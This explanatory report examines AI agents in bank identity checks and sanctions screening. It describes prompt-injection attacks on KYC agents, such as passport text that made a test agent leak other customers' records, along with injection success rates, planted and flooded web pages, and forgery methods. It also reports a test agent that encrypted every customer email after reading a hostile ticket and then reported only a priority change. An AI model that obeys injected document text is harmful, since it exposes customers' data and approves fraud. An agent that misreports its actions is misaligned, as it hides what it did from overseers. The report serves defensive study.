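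A general model can help by checking whether a document makes sense and telling a reviewer what looks wrong, but its accuracy on one country's cards is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which probably make fewer mistakes. Before a bank lets an agent approve anyone, it should still measure, on its own documents, how often the agent accepts fakes and how often it rejects genuine documents. The bank also has to consider that a document may contain text meant to instruct the agent.

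Current image generators leave some clues that an identity card is forged. When Das and colleagues had AI rewrite text on identity cards, it reproduced the characters correctly in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. Software that checks for malformed characters could catch many such forgeries today, but this will probably stop working soon as image generators improve.

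### What forged applications have in common

Criminals who apply many times tend to reuse phones, accomplices and card templates, and the repetition can expose them even when each document looks genuine. Better image software can fix a malformed character, but a forger would still need a new phone, accomplice and card template for every application to avoid repetition. In the FATF scan's case of the suspicious photographs, a reused background exposed the company.

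In *Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) at Persona, an identity verification company, looked for repetition in the documents themselves. Their model converts each picture of a document into 512 numbers, chosen so that documents with the same layout are close together. A forger's template usually differs slightly from the genuine layout, and copies made from it share those differences, so the copies can form their own cluster.

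The team trained the model on US documents and then applied it to 20,448 Canadian ones. It found 276 forgeries, including 222 that existing detectors had missed. The team could also start from one confirmed fake and find related ones that ordinary links between account records had not connected. These were physical forgeries, and the count leaves out any fakes that both the model and the existing detectors missed. Even so, finding 222 additional forgeries is a strong result for a model trained only on US documents.

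Shared templates are likely to remain common because forgers sell to many customers. According to the survey by Das and colleagues, the underground service OnlyFake sold more than 10,000 AI-generated documents at about $15 each before its operator was arrested. Two criminals who have never met may therefore send banks forgeries with the same flaws.

| Shared feature | Why criminals reuse it | Innocent explanation | How well the signal should last |
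|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Few accomplices will appear on camera | Twins, or a mistaken match | Well, unless deepfake videos pass the liveness check |
| Background | They take the pictures in one place | A family home or a photo shop | Poorly, because software can replace it |
| Device | Phones cost money | Families and borrowed phones | Fairly well, but less so against brokers with many phones |
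| Template | One forger supplies many buyers | None, if the flaw is absent from genuine documents | Until the forger changes the template |

If the faces in the April 2025 case all belonged to the eight suspects, at least one suspect appeared on three or more of the 21 cards. Merging two faces changes the portrait on the card, but the selfies would still have shown the same few people. A bank that compared new selfies with earlier ones could have noticed the repeated faces.

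Searching a large database produces false matches. If the software mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons, each new applicant at a bank with two million customers would match two strangers on average. If the bank searched only its latest 20,000 applications, it would get one false match for every 50 applicants, few enough for staff to check. It could then search the full database only when a device or template also matched.

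As with mule accounts, spreading applications across firms weakens all of these signals. The group arrested in October 2025 sent about three applications to each of seven firms. Sharing photographs of applicants' faces between firms would raise serious privacy problems. Firms could more easily share descriptions of forged templates, which need not identify any customer.

The first forgery from a new template has no earlier one to match, so a bank should also search its old files whenever it confirms a fake. This would make the second reviews that FinCEN describes more systematic. The lender Sun Finance tested some of the tools needed for such searches in a six-week trial in late 2025, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Sun Finance automates ID extraction and fraud detection with generative AI* (2026). Its system used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse images and a separate model to convert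 them into numbers, as Persona's does.

A compliance agent needs the results of these searches, and a person should check any match before the bank accuses someone. If the bank then refuses the applicant, it should avoid revealing which feature matched.

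## KYC agents that read hostile documents

The forged identity cards in Hong Kong gave banks false facts. A document can also contain text meant to manipulate the software that reads it. At a San Francisco conference in March 2026, TrendAI (2026), part of the security company Trend Micro, showed that text in a passport image could lead a KYC agent to copy other customers' passport records into the applicant's own record, where the applicant could see them. This was a laboratory test on a system TrendAI had built, with invented customers.

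### The passport test

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a test system that follows a typical onboarding process. The applicant uploads a passport image through a web page, and text recognition software turns the image into plain text. A language model agent, which receives only the text and never the image, picks out details such as the name, date of birth and document number and writes them to a database. The web page then shows the details to the applicant, who confirms them.

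The confirmation page normally shows applicants only their own details. In the attack, the agent treated part of the passport's text as another task, and the page also displayed other people's details. The agent had permission for every database operation it performed, so ordinary access controls would not have blocked any of them.

TrendAI then used software to generate 200 texts and tried each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. This is a low threshold, because one successful text out of 200 is enough to meet it. TrendAI presents the results as a sign of how widespread the weakness is, and they are a poor guide to how often an attack on a real bank would work.

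### Why the agent could do so much damage

An applicant could upload one document and view one record, but the agent that processed the document could read and change every record in the database. TrendAI considers this difference in access the root cause. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to do something for them that they lack the power to do themselves.

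Many conventional programs also have full access to a database, but they are safer here because a program that copies a passport number does the same thing whatever the passport says. A language model reads the passport alongside its instructions and may act on either. The leak required both full database access and a model that could follow instructions in a document. A bank can prevent it by removing either condition, and reducing the agent's access is much easier than making a model ignore every instruction a document might contain.

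TrendAI expects agents with wide access to have the same weakness when they read payslips, tax returns or dispute forms as when they read passports. A screening agent also reads web pages that the customer may have written.

### Leaked records and wrongly approved customers

TrendAI's test showed that an agent could be made to leak data. The agent only extracted details and did not decide whether to accept applicants, so the test did not show an agent approving a customer it should have refused. A launderer would usually care more about getting approved, but leaked records are useful too, because an impostor needs real names, birth dates and document numbers to pass a bank's check against outside records.

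The closest evidence on wrong approvals comes from lending. In *PIBench*, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) tested 16 models as loan underwriting agents for Taktile, which sells software for such decisions. They wrote 53 attacks, some meant to get a high-risk applicant approved and others to extract personal data. An agent passed if it rated the applicant as high risk, did not recommend approval and leaked nothing.

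The models passed 93.2% of the time on average. Five never failed, while the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 72.7% of the time. In one case it recommended approval because a doctored bank statement gave a false credit score, although the true score was in the application data.

Roelofs and colleagues then marked all material from outside the lender and told the models to treat it as information only. The average rose to 97.7%. In 400 runs on honest applications written to look like attacks, no model raised a false alarm. Marking outside text takes little effort and does some good, so banks have little reason to skip it.

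Most of the remaining failures came from the more elaborate uploaded documents. These included a forged due diligence report that contained no instructions but offered an innocent explanation for every warning sign. Marking such a report as outside material can't help much, because an underwriting agent is supposed to weigh the information in it. The lender has to check with the firm that supposedly wrote it.

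Taktile tested its own defence against its own attacks, with fairly few runs. The percentages are consistent with about 110 runs per model with marking and 110 without. A model that never fails in 110 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

### Five limits and what they cost

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, TrendAI is sceptical of firewalls and lists of known attack texts, because an attacker can always reword the text. It prefers limits that still hold when the agent is following the attacker's instructions. A bank can apply these limits in roughly the order a document moves through its systems.

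#### Fixed-format extraction

The bank decides in advance which fields the agent may return and the format of each, such as a date, a country code from a list, or a document number of limited length. TrendAI's agent had a list of fields to fill in, but nothing checked their contents before they reached the database. A list of fields therefore offers little protection unless software also enforces a narrow format for each one.

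Anything that doesn't fit a narrow format gets lost or rejected, so honest people with very long names or unusual documents will have to wait for a member of staff. Narrow formats also do little to prevent wrong approvals, because a false birth date has the same format as a true one.

#### Access to one record

TrendAI's agent needed the table of passport records to do its job, so the bank could not deny it access. The database can instead return only the current applicant's row, whatever query the agent sends. With this restriction, an agent following the same injected text would have had no other customers' records to copy.

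Confining an agent to one applicant's record makes fraud harder to detect, because the agent can't look for faces, devices or document templates that recur across applications. Separate software can run those comparisons and give the agent only the result, such as that the template matches one used in two earlier refused applications. Even with this restriction, the agent could write something false in the applicant's own record, such as a low risk rating.

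#### Separating the reader from the model that acts

One model reads the document but has no tools. A second model can update records or request a sanctions check, but it sees only the details that the first model passes on in a fixed format, never the document itself. The separation depends on this format, because free text could carry the injected instructions to the second model.

The acting model loses a lot of context this way. For example, the import company might submit a letter explaining why its registered name differs from the name on its lease. A short list of fields can't hold that explanation, so the bank has to either send the case to a person or widen the format and accept more risk. Banks may also have to build the separation themselves, since none of the mainstream agent tools had adopted strict designs of this kind by May 2026, according to *Inside the lethal trifecta*,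 an article by the security company Sophos.

#### Checks by ordinary code

Conventional software can sit between the agent and the database and allow only listed operations on listed fields. It can also check facts. For example, passports carry check digits that expose reading errors and careless forgeries. In the lending test, a rule accepting credit scores only from the credit bureau would have defeated the doctored bank statement.

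Of the five limits, this one probably prevents the most wrong approvals. A bank can write code that refuses to open an account until the sanctions search, the face comparison and the data match have all returned acceptable results, whatever the model has written about the applicant. But somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and the rules will block some legitimate work that nobody foresaw. They also can't judge whether a business plan makes sense, which is the sort of question banks wanted a language model for.

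#### Human approval

In another of TrendAI's tests, an agent that sorted support tickets encrypted every customer's email address after reading a hostile ticket. It then reported only that it had updated the ticket's priority. A person approving actions from such reports would have missed the encryption. TrendAI therefore wants reviewers to see the database operation itself and the number of records it affects. For a KYC decision, the reviewer also needs the original document and the text the software extracted from it.

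Human review takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use an agent. A bank that promises an answer in under a minute can't have a person look at every file. If it sends reviewers too many files, they will start to approve them unread. TrendAI suggests letting routine operations through and having people review only unusual ones, such as bulk changes. That works better against data leaks than against wrong approvals, because approving a customer is a routine operation. Banks could reserve full review for higher-risk applicants and a random sample of the rest.

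### How often current models follow injected text

A bank would need these limits less if models almost never followed injected text. Developers publish some figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) is the card for its two mass-market models. Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% in tests with instructions hidden in outside material, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

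Those scores may be somewhat too high. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses because its latest models had outgrown the common robustness tests. 鲍 reports that OpenAI used this method to both train and test the GPT-6 models. A model may do worse against an attacker it did not face in training.

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, but ranked between two of its predecessors on safety tests for coding and computer use. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the headline hid this. Both accounts can be right, since a model may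 improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, published in September, described it as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Outside testers have found higher rates. For *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor placed attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and 34.9% succeeded across the first 21 models. The table sets some of its November 2026 results beside figures from the system cards. The Mythos 5 figure comes from *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's June card by the agency Digital Applied, and concerns attackers who adapted across 200 attempts per scenario.

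| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's own test | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | FrontierBreach | 91.4% |

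Fable 5.2 is newer than Mythos 5, so the gap between 0.41% and 10% almost certainly comes from differences between the tests, not a decline in the models. None of these tests used identity documents, and a bank can't tell from them which figure its own system would resemble. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has a reason to design attacks that work, as criminals do.

Newer models generally do better. Grok 4.7 had a rate of 33.3%, down from 91.4% for its predecessor, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a rate of 50.0%, up from 31.4% for Kimi K3. A bank should therefore repeat its own tests whenever its supplier changes the model.

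Some firms add a guardrail, a second model that inspects incoming material for injected text. *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested six models in this role on 9,954 pairs of a web page image and a user's instruction. Each model had to decide whether text on the page conflicted with the instruction, and mark the text responsible. Two models ranked hostile pages above harmless ones almost equally well, but one caught and correctly marked 43% of the attacks and the other only 5%. The best of the six did both for 64%.

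This matters when the guardrail passes its warnings to a person. A reviewer who sees a warning attached to a harmless logo will probably dismiss it, and the attack gets through even though the software detected it. Lee and Choi used web pages, and passports contain far less text, so a guardrail may do better on them. A bank that buys a guardrail should still test whether it marks the right text.

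### Cheap attempts and the evidence they leave

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of the rates above. The figure of 44 attempts matches the number of account applications sent by the Hong Kong group arrested in April 2025.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 44 attempts | 200 attempts |
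|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 4% | 17% | 56% |
| 2.4% | 22% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |

PromptArmor's figures fit 210 runs per model, probably 42 cases with five runs each, so it seems reasonable to treat them as rates per attempt. But real attempts are not independent. A text that fails once will probably fail again on the same model, which makes the later columns too high. An attacker who revises the text after each failure may do better than the table shows. Few developers publish enough data to test this. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, did not show how success rates changed over repeated attempts.

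The main reply is that every failed attempt gives the bank evidence. There is no innocent reason for a passport to contain instructions for a computer, so one confirmed case is much stronger evidence against an applicant than a blurred photograph or a mismatched address. Roelofs and colleagues found that a model may mention the injected text when it explains its decision, and they suggest that lenders record these mentions. TrendAI recommends adding decoy records of fake customers. No legitimate task would involve these records, so any attempt to read one raises an alarm. Banks can also monitor the agent's logs for unusual activity.

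How much this helps depends on how many failures the bank notices. Suppose 2.4% of attempts succeed, the bank notices a fifth of the failures, and the first one it notices ends the campaign. Then about 19.5% of attempts end in detection, and the attacker tries again after any other failure. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 2.4 / (2.4 + 19.5), or about 11%. If the bank notices only one failure in twenty, the chance rises to 33%, and if it notices none, a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed.

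So even a modest detection rate helps a lot, but only if the bank can recognise when the same person applies again. The bank also has to keep the text it extracts from rejected documents. If its software records a passport containing injected instructions as "unreadable" and asks for a better picture, the bank loses the evidence and the attacker gets another attempt.

A bank also can't gather evidence from attempts it never receives. TrendAI did its 2,600 runs on its own system, and a criminal could rehearse privately too, although the results would be only a rough guide without knowledge of the bank's instructions and tools. Limits on the agent's access are the better protection here, because they hold no matter how well the criminal has rehearsed the text.

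### Whether to keep language models out of document intake

Konstantin Bulatov draws a more radical conclusion from TrendAI's test. In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov argues that banks should never give language models raw text from customers' documents. They should leave intake to text recognition software, he argues, because it behaves predictably and does not interpret what it reads as a command. Bulatov is chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells such software for identity documents, so the advice favours the firm's product, though the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

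Bulatov's account of the test differs from TrendAI's on where the stolen data went. Bulatov says the agent sent it to an outside address, while TrendAI says it appeared on the applicant's own confirmation page. A bank that only blocked outgoing connections would not have stopped the leak TrendAI describes.

The test system already used text recognition software, which read the injected text correctly and passed it on to the model, so better text recognition would not have helped. The stricter part of Bulatov's proposal would have helped, because it requires that no language model sees the text afterwards.

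That is good advice for passports and identity cards. Their layout is standard, the bank needs only a few details, and conventional software can read and check them. A language model adds little, except that it can notice contradictions that specialised forgery detectors miss, and it can do that without access to the bank's records.

The proposal is much harder to apply to company papers. Ownership charts, leases and letters come in many different layouts, and Goldman Sachs wants agents to extract names and ownership links from them. Without a language model, the bank would have to return the work to analysts, who are slower and also make mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, suggests a compromise. It advises firms that deploy agents to restrict the agents' access, check their inputs and outputs, and keep logs.

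A bank can address most of Bulatov's concern by letting a language model read the complicated documents without giving it tools or access to other customers' data. Injected text could still distort what the model reports about one company. A lying applicant poses much the same problem, and the bank could handle both by checking the reported owners against the official company register before it opens the account.

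## Screening agents that search names and news

A company register can confirm who owns the import company, but it doesn't show whether an owner is under sanctions or has a history of fraud. Screening is meant to find that out, but the customer supplies the name the agent searches for and may have written some of the web pages it finds. So a customer can try to deceive the agent without forging anything, by keeping bad results out of the search.

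### How banks match names

One person's name can take many forms. Arabic and Russian names have no single spelling in the Latin alphabet, some people use aliases, and clerks drop middle names or change the word order. An exact comparison would miss these variants, so banks use fuzzy matching, software that scores how similar two names look, usually from 0 to 100. One common method counts how many letters must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into the other. Another first alphabetizes the words in each name, so that word order doesn't matter. Any pair that scores above the bank's threshold raises an alert.

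If the threshold for a name match is high, the agent misses sanctioned people whose names have unfamiliar spellings. Lowering it raises more alerts on honest customers with similar names, and an analyst has to clear each alert. Banks tend to accept many false alarms because missing a sanctioned person can bring a fine.

Screening software still misses people, even when the customer uses no obvious trick. In February 2023 a person under British sanctions opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, with a British passport that spelled their name slightly differently from the sanctions list. The differences were of a kind common when Russian names are written in English. The software raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth about £77,000, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British financial sanctions.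 OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested how well firms' systems handle such variants. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when the name matched the list exactly, and 75% did so when the spelling differed slightly. The wording suggests that the FCA counted only alerts, in which case the figures leave out names that raised none.

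### The Federal Reserve study

Language models might do better because they can use information about names that counting letters misses. Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this at the US Federal Reserve Board in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They compared each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists with four others, making 2,756 comparisons in total: an identical copy, a random entry, a plausible variant, and a lookalike that belonged to someone else. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike was "Haven Banking Co."

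Four large language models and four smaller ones scored every pair from 0 to 100. The strongest fuzzy-matching system chose among several methods after software had expanded common abbreviations. On average across alert thresholds from 80 to 95, the large models raised 92% fewer false alarms than this system and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms than the fuzzy-matching system and found as many true matches as the large models.

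The fuzzy methods gave variants and lookalikes similar scores, so no threshold could separate them well. The language models' scores were mostly close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. This is convenient but removes a safety margin. A bank worried about missed matches can lower the threshold of a fuzzy system, but a language model that scores a true match near 0 will miss it at any sensible threshold.

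The main drawback of the large models that Allen and Hatfield measured was their speed. They took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven thousandths of a second. A combined system, in which fuzzy matching settles the clear cases and a language model handles the rest, cut the time by 45% without losing accuracy. The combined system took about 50 seconds with the fastest large model. Allen and Hatfield don't give a price in dollars or estimate how much staff time fewer false alarms would save.

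If fuzzy matching gives a true match a very low score, the combined system never passes it to the language model. This test could hardly reveal that weakness, because Allen and Hatfield set the limits for "clear" cases using the same data they tested the system on. GPT-4o had also written the variants to be subtle and plausible, and nobody was trying to evade the system.

The study also left out people's names, because the US lists contain so many transliterations. All ten countries in the study mainly use the Latin alphabet, while the most common original languages on the lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The 92% therefore applies to an easier problem than the one Bank of Scotland failed to handle.

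### People's names and the alerts a model clears

For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists, many with altered names or slightly different dates of birth. Huyut searched for them first with fuzzy matching alone, then with fuzzy matching and a model that converts names in any script into numbers and compares the numbers. The table gives the share of sanctioned people for whom each version raised an alert.

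| Form of the customer's name | Fuzzy matching | With the added model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name on the list | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Three language models that a bank can run on its own computers then reviewed the alerts, as a junior analyst would. The written policy let them clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different name. On alerts from fuzzy matching alone, a simple rule that checked only dates of birth sent 298 innocent customers on for further investigation, while the three models sent 206, 86 and 7.

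But the models also cleared about 2% of the sanctioned people who had raised an alert. At first, the date rule appeared to do no better than the models, and all three models passed the safety test that Huyut had registered in advance. Huyut then found that 21 of the artificial customers had the wrong dates by mistake. With those customers excluded, the rule cleared no sanctioned people and all three models failed the test.

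Each model made a different kind of mistake. One treated small date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another treated the same name in a different word order as a different name. The third usually described the match correctly but cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary software can catch this mistake by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision.

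Huyut recommends leaving dates to a rule and having people review a sample of the alerts that the model clears. Both are sensible, but neither helps with the 83 of 1,200 sanctioned people whom fuzzy matching missed before any model saw them. That is about four times as many as a typical model cleared by mistake.

Other evidence also suggests that transliteration is the weak spot. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports that the best language models scored 98 to 99% on 756,000 pairs of records labelled by analysts, while a rule-based matcher scored 91.3%. The rules tended to match too many records, and the models were weaker on names written in different scripts.

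When records contain more than a name, a language model can use the other details to compare them. OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned people and political office holders, uses language models to find duplicate entries. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes two Austrian deputy councillors whose entries a conventional matcher gave a similarity of 0.97. The model identified that they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. It has also made basic mistakes, such as treating it as unlikely that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

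### The Luxembourg adverse media agent

An adverse media search has to find relevant pages on the open web and judge what they say about the customer, whereas a sanctions list is a fixed set of names. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built at the University of Luxembourg to do adverse media searches.

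The agent searches Google for a name and takes the first ten results. Software downloads the pages, removes menus and advertisements, and splits the text into passages. A language model then scores each page from 0 to 1 on three questions, using the passages most relevant to them: whether the page describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. The agent averages the scores for each question across all the pages. Finally, the model uses the scores and the reasons behind them to rate, from 0 to 1, how risky it would be to do business with the person.

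The team tested four groups of people. The low-risk group was computer scientists who publish a lot, because the team assumed few of them launder money. The table shows each group's average final score with three models.

| Test group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Political office holders | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
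| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The agent separated scientists from sanctioned people very well, but this adds little for a bank that already checks the sanctions lists. A search for a sanctioned person probably also returns pages announcing the sanctions. The watchlist group, which includes people whom financial regulators have fined, banned or warned investors about, is a more informative test. Its average score was much closer to the scientists' than to the sanctioned people's. Chernakov and colleagues don't report how many people each group contained or how many a bank would miss at a given cut-off.

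None of the people in the test tried to deceive the agent. Chernakov and colleagues took their names from databases and searched for them as written. They acknowledge that the agent reads only English sources and misses any report that the search engine ranks below tenth place. An agent needs to recognise bad news that is easy to find, and the results show that this one can, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a customer who has worked to hide such news.

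### A name field that changed the search

Unit21, a US company, sells agents that search for adverse media and write up investigations. In early 2026 it hired the security firm Doyensec to attack its platform. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026), published on Unit21's website, describes the results.

Unit21's software copied the name from the customer's record into a web search. Search engines treat certain characters as commands that change the search, and the software didn't remove them. The testers created a record for a well-known person and added one such character to the name. The search then returned material about somebody else, and the agent's summary contained no adverse media on the real subject. An investigator would have seen a finished check with a clean result.

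Unit21 fixed the flaw by removing these characters before the search. Other firms can do the same, but because some genuine names contain punctuation, they should check that a search for the cleaned name still finds the right person.

The damage happened in the ordinary code that built the search, before the model summarised the pages it received. No hostile instruction reached the model, so this was not prompt injection, and a guardrail looking for injected instructions would have found nothing.

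Doyensec also tested for prompt injection and, according to Perelman, found no complete path from injected text to a harmful result. Unit21 credits its design, in which ordinary code gathers the data and the model can't write database queries or decide how to search. That is consistent with the case for limiting KYC agents' access. But the attack that did work exploited a flaw in this ordinary code, so the code needs security testing as much as the model does.

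This account comes from the vendor, Unit21, where Perelman leads product marketing. The article doesn't include how many attacks Doyensec tried or which models the agents used. The admitted flaw is the most believable part, since a seller has little reason to invent one. The reassuring result on prompt injection is harder to judge without Doyensec's report.

### Telling an empty result from a clean one

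A search for bad news can come back empty because there is none, or because the query is wrong, the list is incomplete or the relevant page won't load. An agent may write the same sentence in each case. Analysts notice false alarms because they have to clear them, but a false clean result creates no work, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

Starling, a British app-based bank, went more than five years without noticing such a fault. From July 2017, a wrong setting made its screening software compare individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the British sanctions list, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). From July 2022 to January 2023, the software raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers at all. Starling kept no figures on alert volumes and had no method for testing the system, so the lack of alerts raised no concern until an internal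 review.

After the repair, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts, or 14 for every 1,000 customers. At that rate, the chance of getting no alerts from 1,000 customers is about one in a million, if alerts arise independently. Counting alerts would have exposed the fault within days. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £29 million for the faulty screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

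A bank can't use confirmed matches in the same way, because they are too rare. According to the FCA, 95% of the firms that reported using automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022. A firm with a broken system and a firm with no sanctioned customers would both report zero matches. In the FCA's tests, some long names exceeded a system's character limit, and their screening failed without raising an alert.

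#### Known positive test names

Banks can find such faults by regularly running names that should raise an alert through the live system. According to the industry association UK Finance, the FCA tests the firms it supervises this way, using an artificial data set that the firms load into their own systems.

The mix of names in a test matters more than the number. Starling's software would have passed a test of only sanctioned British residents, but failed if the test had included sanctioned people from anywhere else. In Huyut's experiment, testing a thousand exact names would have found no fault, but testing just ten Turkish spellings of Arabic names would have had about a 98% chance of finding the weakness (1 − 0.69¹⁰). Rarer faults require more test names. If a system misses 2% of a certain kind of name, a bank needs to test about 150 names of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing at least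 one failure.

A bank should test an adverse media agent on obscure people with a documented record. A famous fraudster may appear in the language model's training data, so the agent could report the fraud even if its search failed. The bank should also require the agent to produce the page where it found the bad news.

Test names show whether the system works in general, but they would not have revealed an attack like the one on Unit21, where the fault appeared only for a customer with a special character in the name field.

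#### A second, independent search

The bank can run a second search to catch manipulation of a single record. If each search misses 10% of adverse reports, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. But if both copy the name from the same altered field, the second adds almost nothing. The second search should take the name from a different source, such as the company register or the passport's chip, and use a different search engine or a news archive.

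Bank of Scotland's second search, a separate check for political office holders, used a commercial list that included the spelling in the passport, and it raised an alert the day after the account opened. Almost two weeks later, a reviewer learned from news reports that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted them. Another £75,000 arrived before the bank restricted the account. OFSI criticised the bank for not telling reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to specialists. A bank that runs two searches therefore needs a rule for when they disagree, and a clean result from one should not cancel an alert from the other.

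OpenSanctions uses a second language model to look for reasons to distrust the first model's decision, and sends disagreements to a person. This helps with errors of judgement, but it can't recover a news report that neither model received, so an adverse media agent with this kind of review still needs the second search.

#### A record of what was searched

The agent's software should save the exact query, the date, the sources searched, the pages returned and the pages it could not read. The Luxembourg agent logs unreadable pages but leaves them out of the score, so if the one critical article won't load, the customer gets a better score than the evidence supports.

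With such a record, ordinary code can replace "no adverse media" with a more exact result. It can report that the agent read several pages about the right person and found nothing bad, that it found only pages about other people, or that it failed to read most of what it found. In the Unit21 test, the second result would have been correct and would have warned the investigator. To tell the right person from a namesake, the agent has to compare details such as age, city or employer. For identity, the Luxembourg agent checks only whether a page describes someone with the same name.

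A bank can't reject everyone who leaves no trace online. Many honest customers have never appeared in the news, and the owner of a month-old company may well be one of them. When a search finds nothing about a customer, the bank should treat that as no evidence either way and base its decision on the other checks.

### Planted and flooded web pages

A customer can change what the agent's search finds without changing the query. They can plant pages containing false or flattering claims, or add so many harmless pages that a damaging report drops out of the results the agent reads.

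The best evidence on planted pages comes from outside anti-money-laundering. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. On average, 13.4% of attacks got the product or service recommended, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

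Attacks worked much better when several apparently separate sources agreed. One page from a fake authority succeeded 14% of the time on average, and three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded 25% of the time. When the three also cited one another, the rate rose to 37%. Repeating a single source didn't help the attacker. Text hidden in a page, the closest thing in the study to classic prompt injection, almost never worked, so the models had evidently learned to resist hidden instructions better than false agreement between sources.

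These percentages don't transfer directly to a bank. Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages had already reached the top of the search results, but getting them there takes time and money. Developers have also released stronger models since the study. And someone with a criminal record usually has to suppress a true story from a newspaper or court, which is harder than promoting an unknown product.

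Flooding suits that purpose better, and averaging the pages' scores makes an agent more vulnerable to it. Suppose three of ten pages report a fraud and score 0.9 for negativity, while the other seven score 0. The average is 0.27. If new harmless pages push two of the reports out of the top ten, the average falls to 0.09. The Luxembourg agent's final step may correct for this, because the model also receives the individual scores, but nobody has tested whether it does. A safer design would send any serious report about the right person to an analyst, however many harmless pages appear with it.

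Some of the material for such attacks already exists online. *SafeSearch* (2025) collected 8,933 websites from Google results, and a language model judged 4.3% of them to be probable content farms, which publish low-value articles to climb the search rankings. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires, and it considers articles placed in commercial media a bigger problem. It predicts that someone will eventually plant injected text in an official biography. Neither OpenSanctions nor Chen and colleagues report a case of a bank customer using planted pages to get past a screening agent.

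The risk is therefore plausible but unproven, and probably greatest for wealthy customers who already pay to manage their reputations. A mule recruiter who needs 50 accounts could more cheaply hire people with no history. A business rival could also plant pages that falsely accuse an innocent customer, and OpenSanctions worries about media coverage that looks adverse but isn't.

Better sources help against both kinds of planting. OpenSanctions relies mainly on parliamentary and government pages and enforcement notices, which customers can't easily edit, and links each claim to its source. A bank can have its agent search court records and regulators' notices separately, so that web pages can't push them out of the results, however many there are. The agent should also count articles that copy one another as one source. If a dozen flattering pages about a customer appeared in the month before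 the application, an analyst should ask why, though honest new businesses advertise too.

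## Simulated criminals that learn from refusals

Police and court records, such as those on TD Bank, rarely show what criminals tried first or what they learned from each refusal. Researchers have therefore built simulated criminals, which let them observe every attempt.

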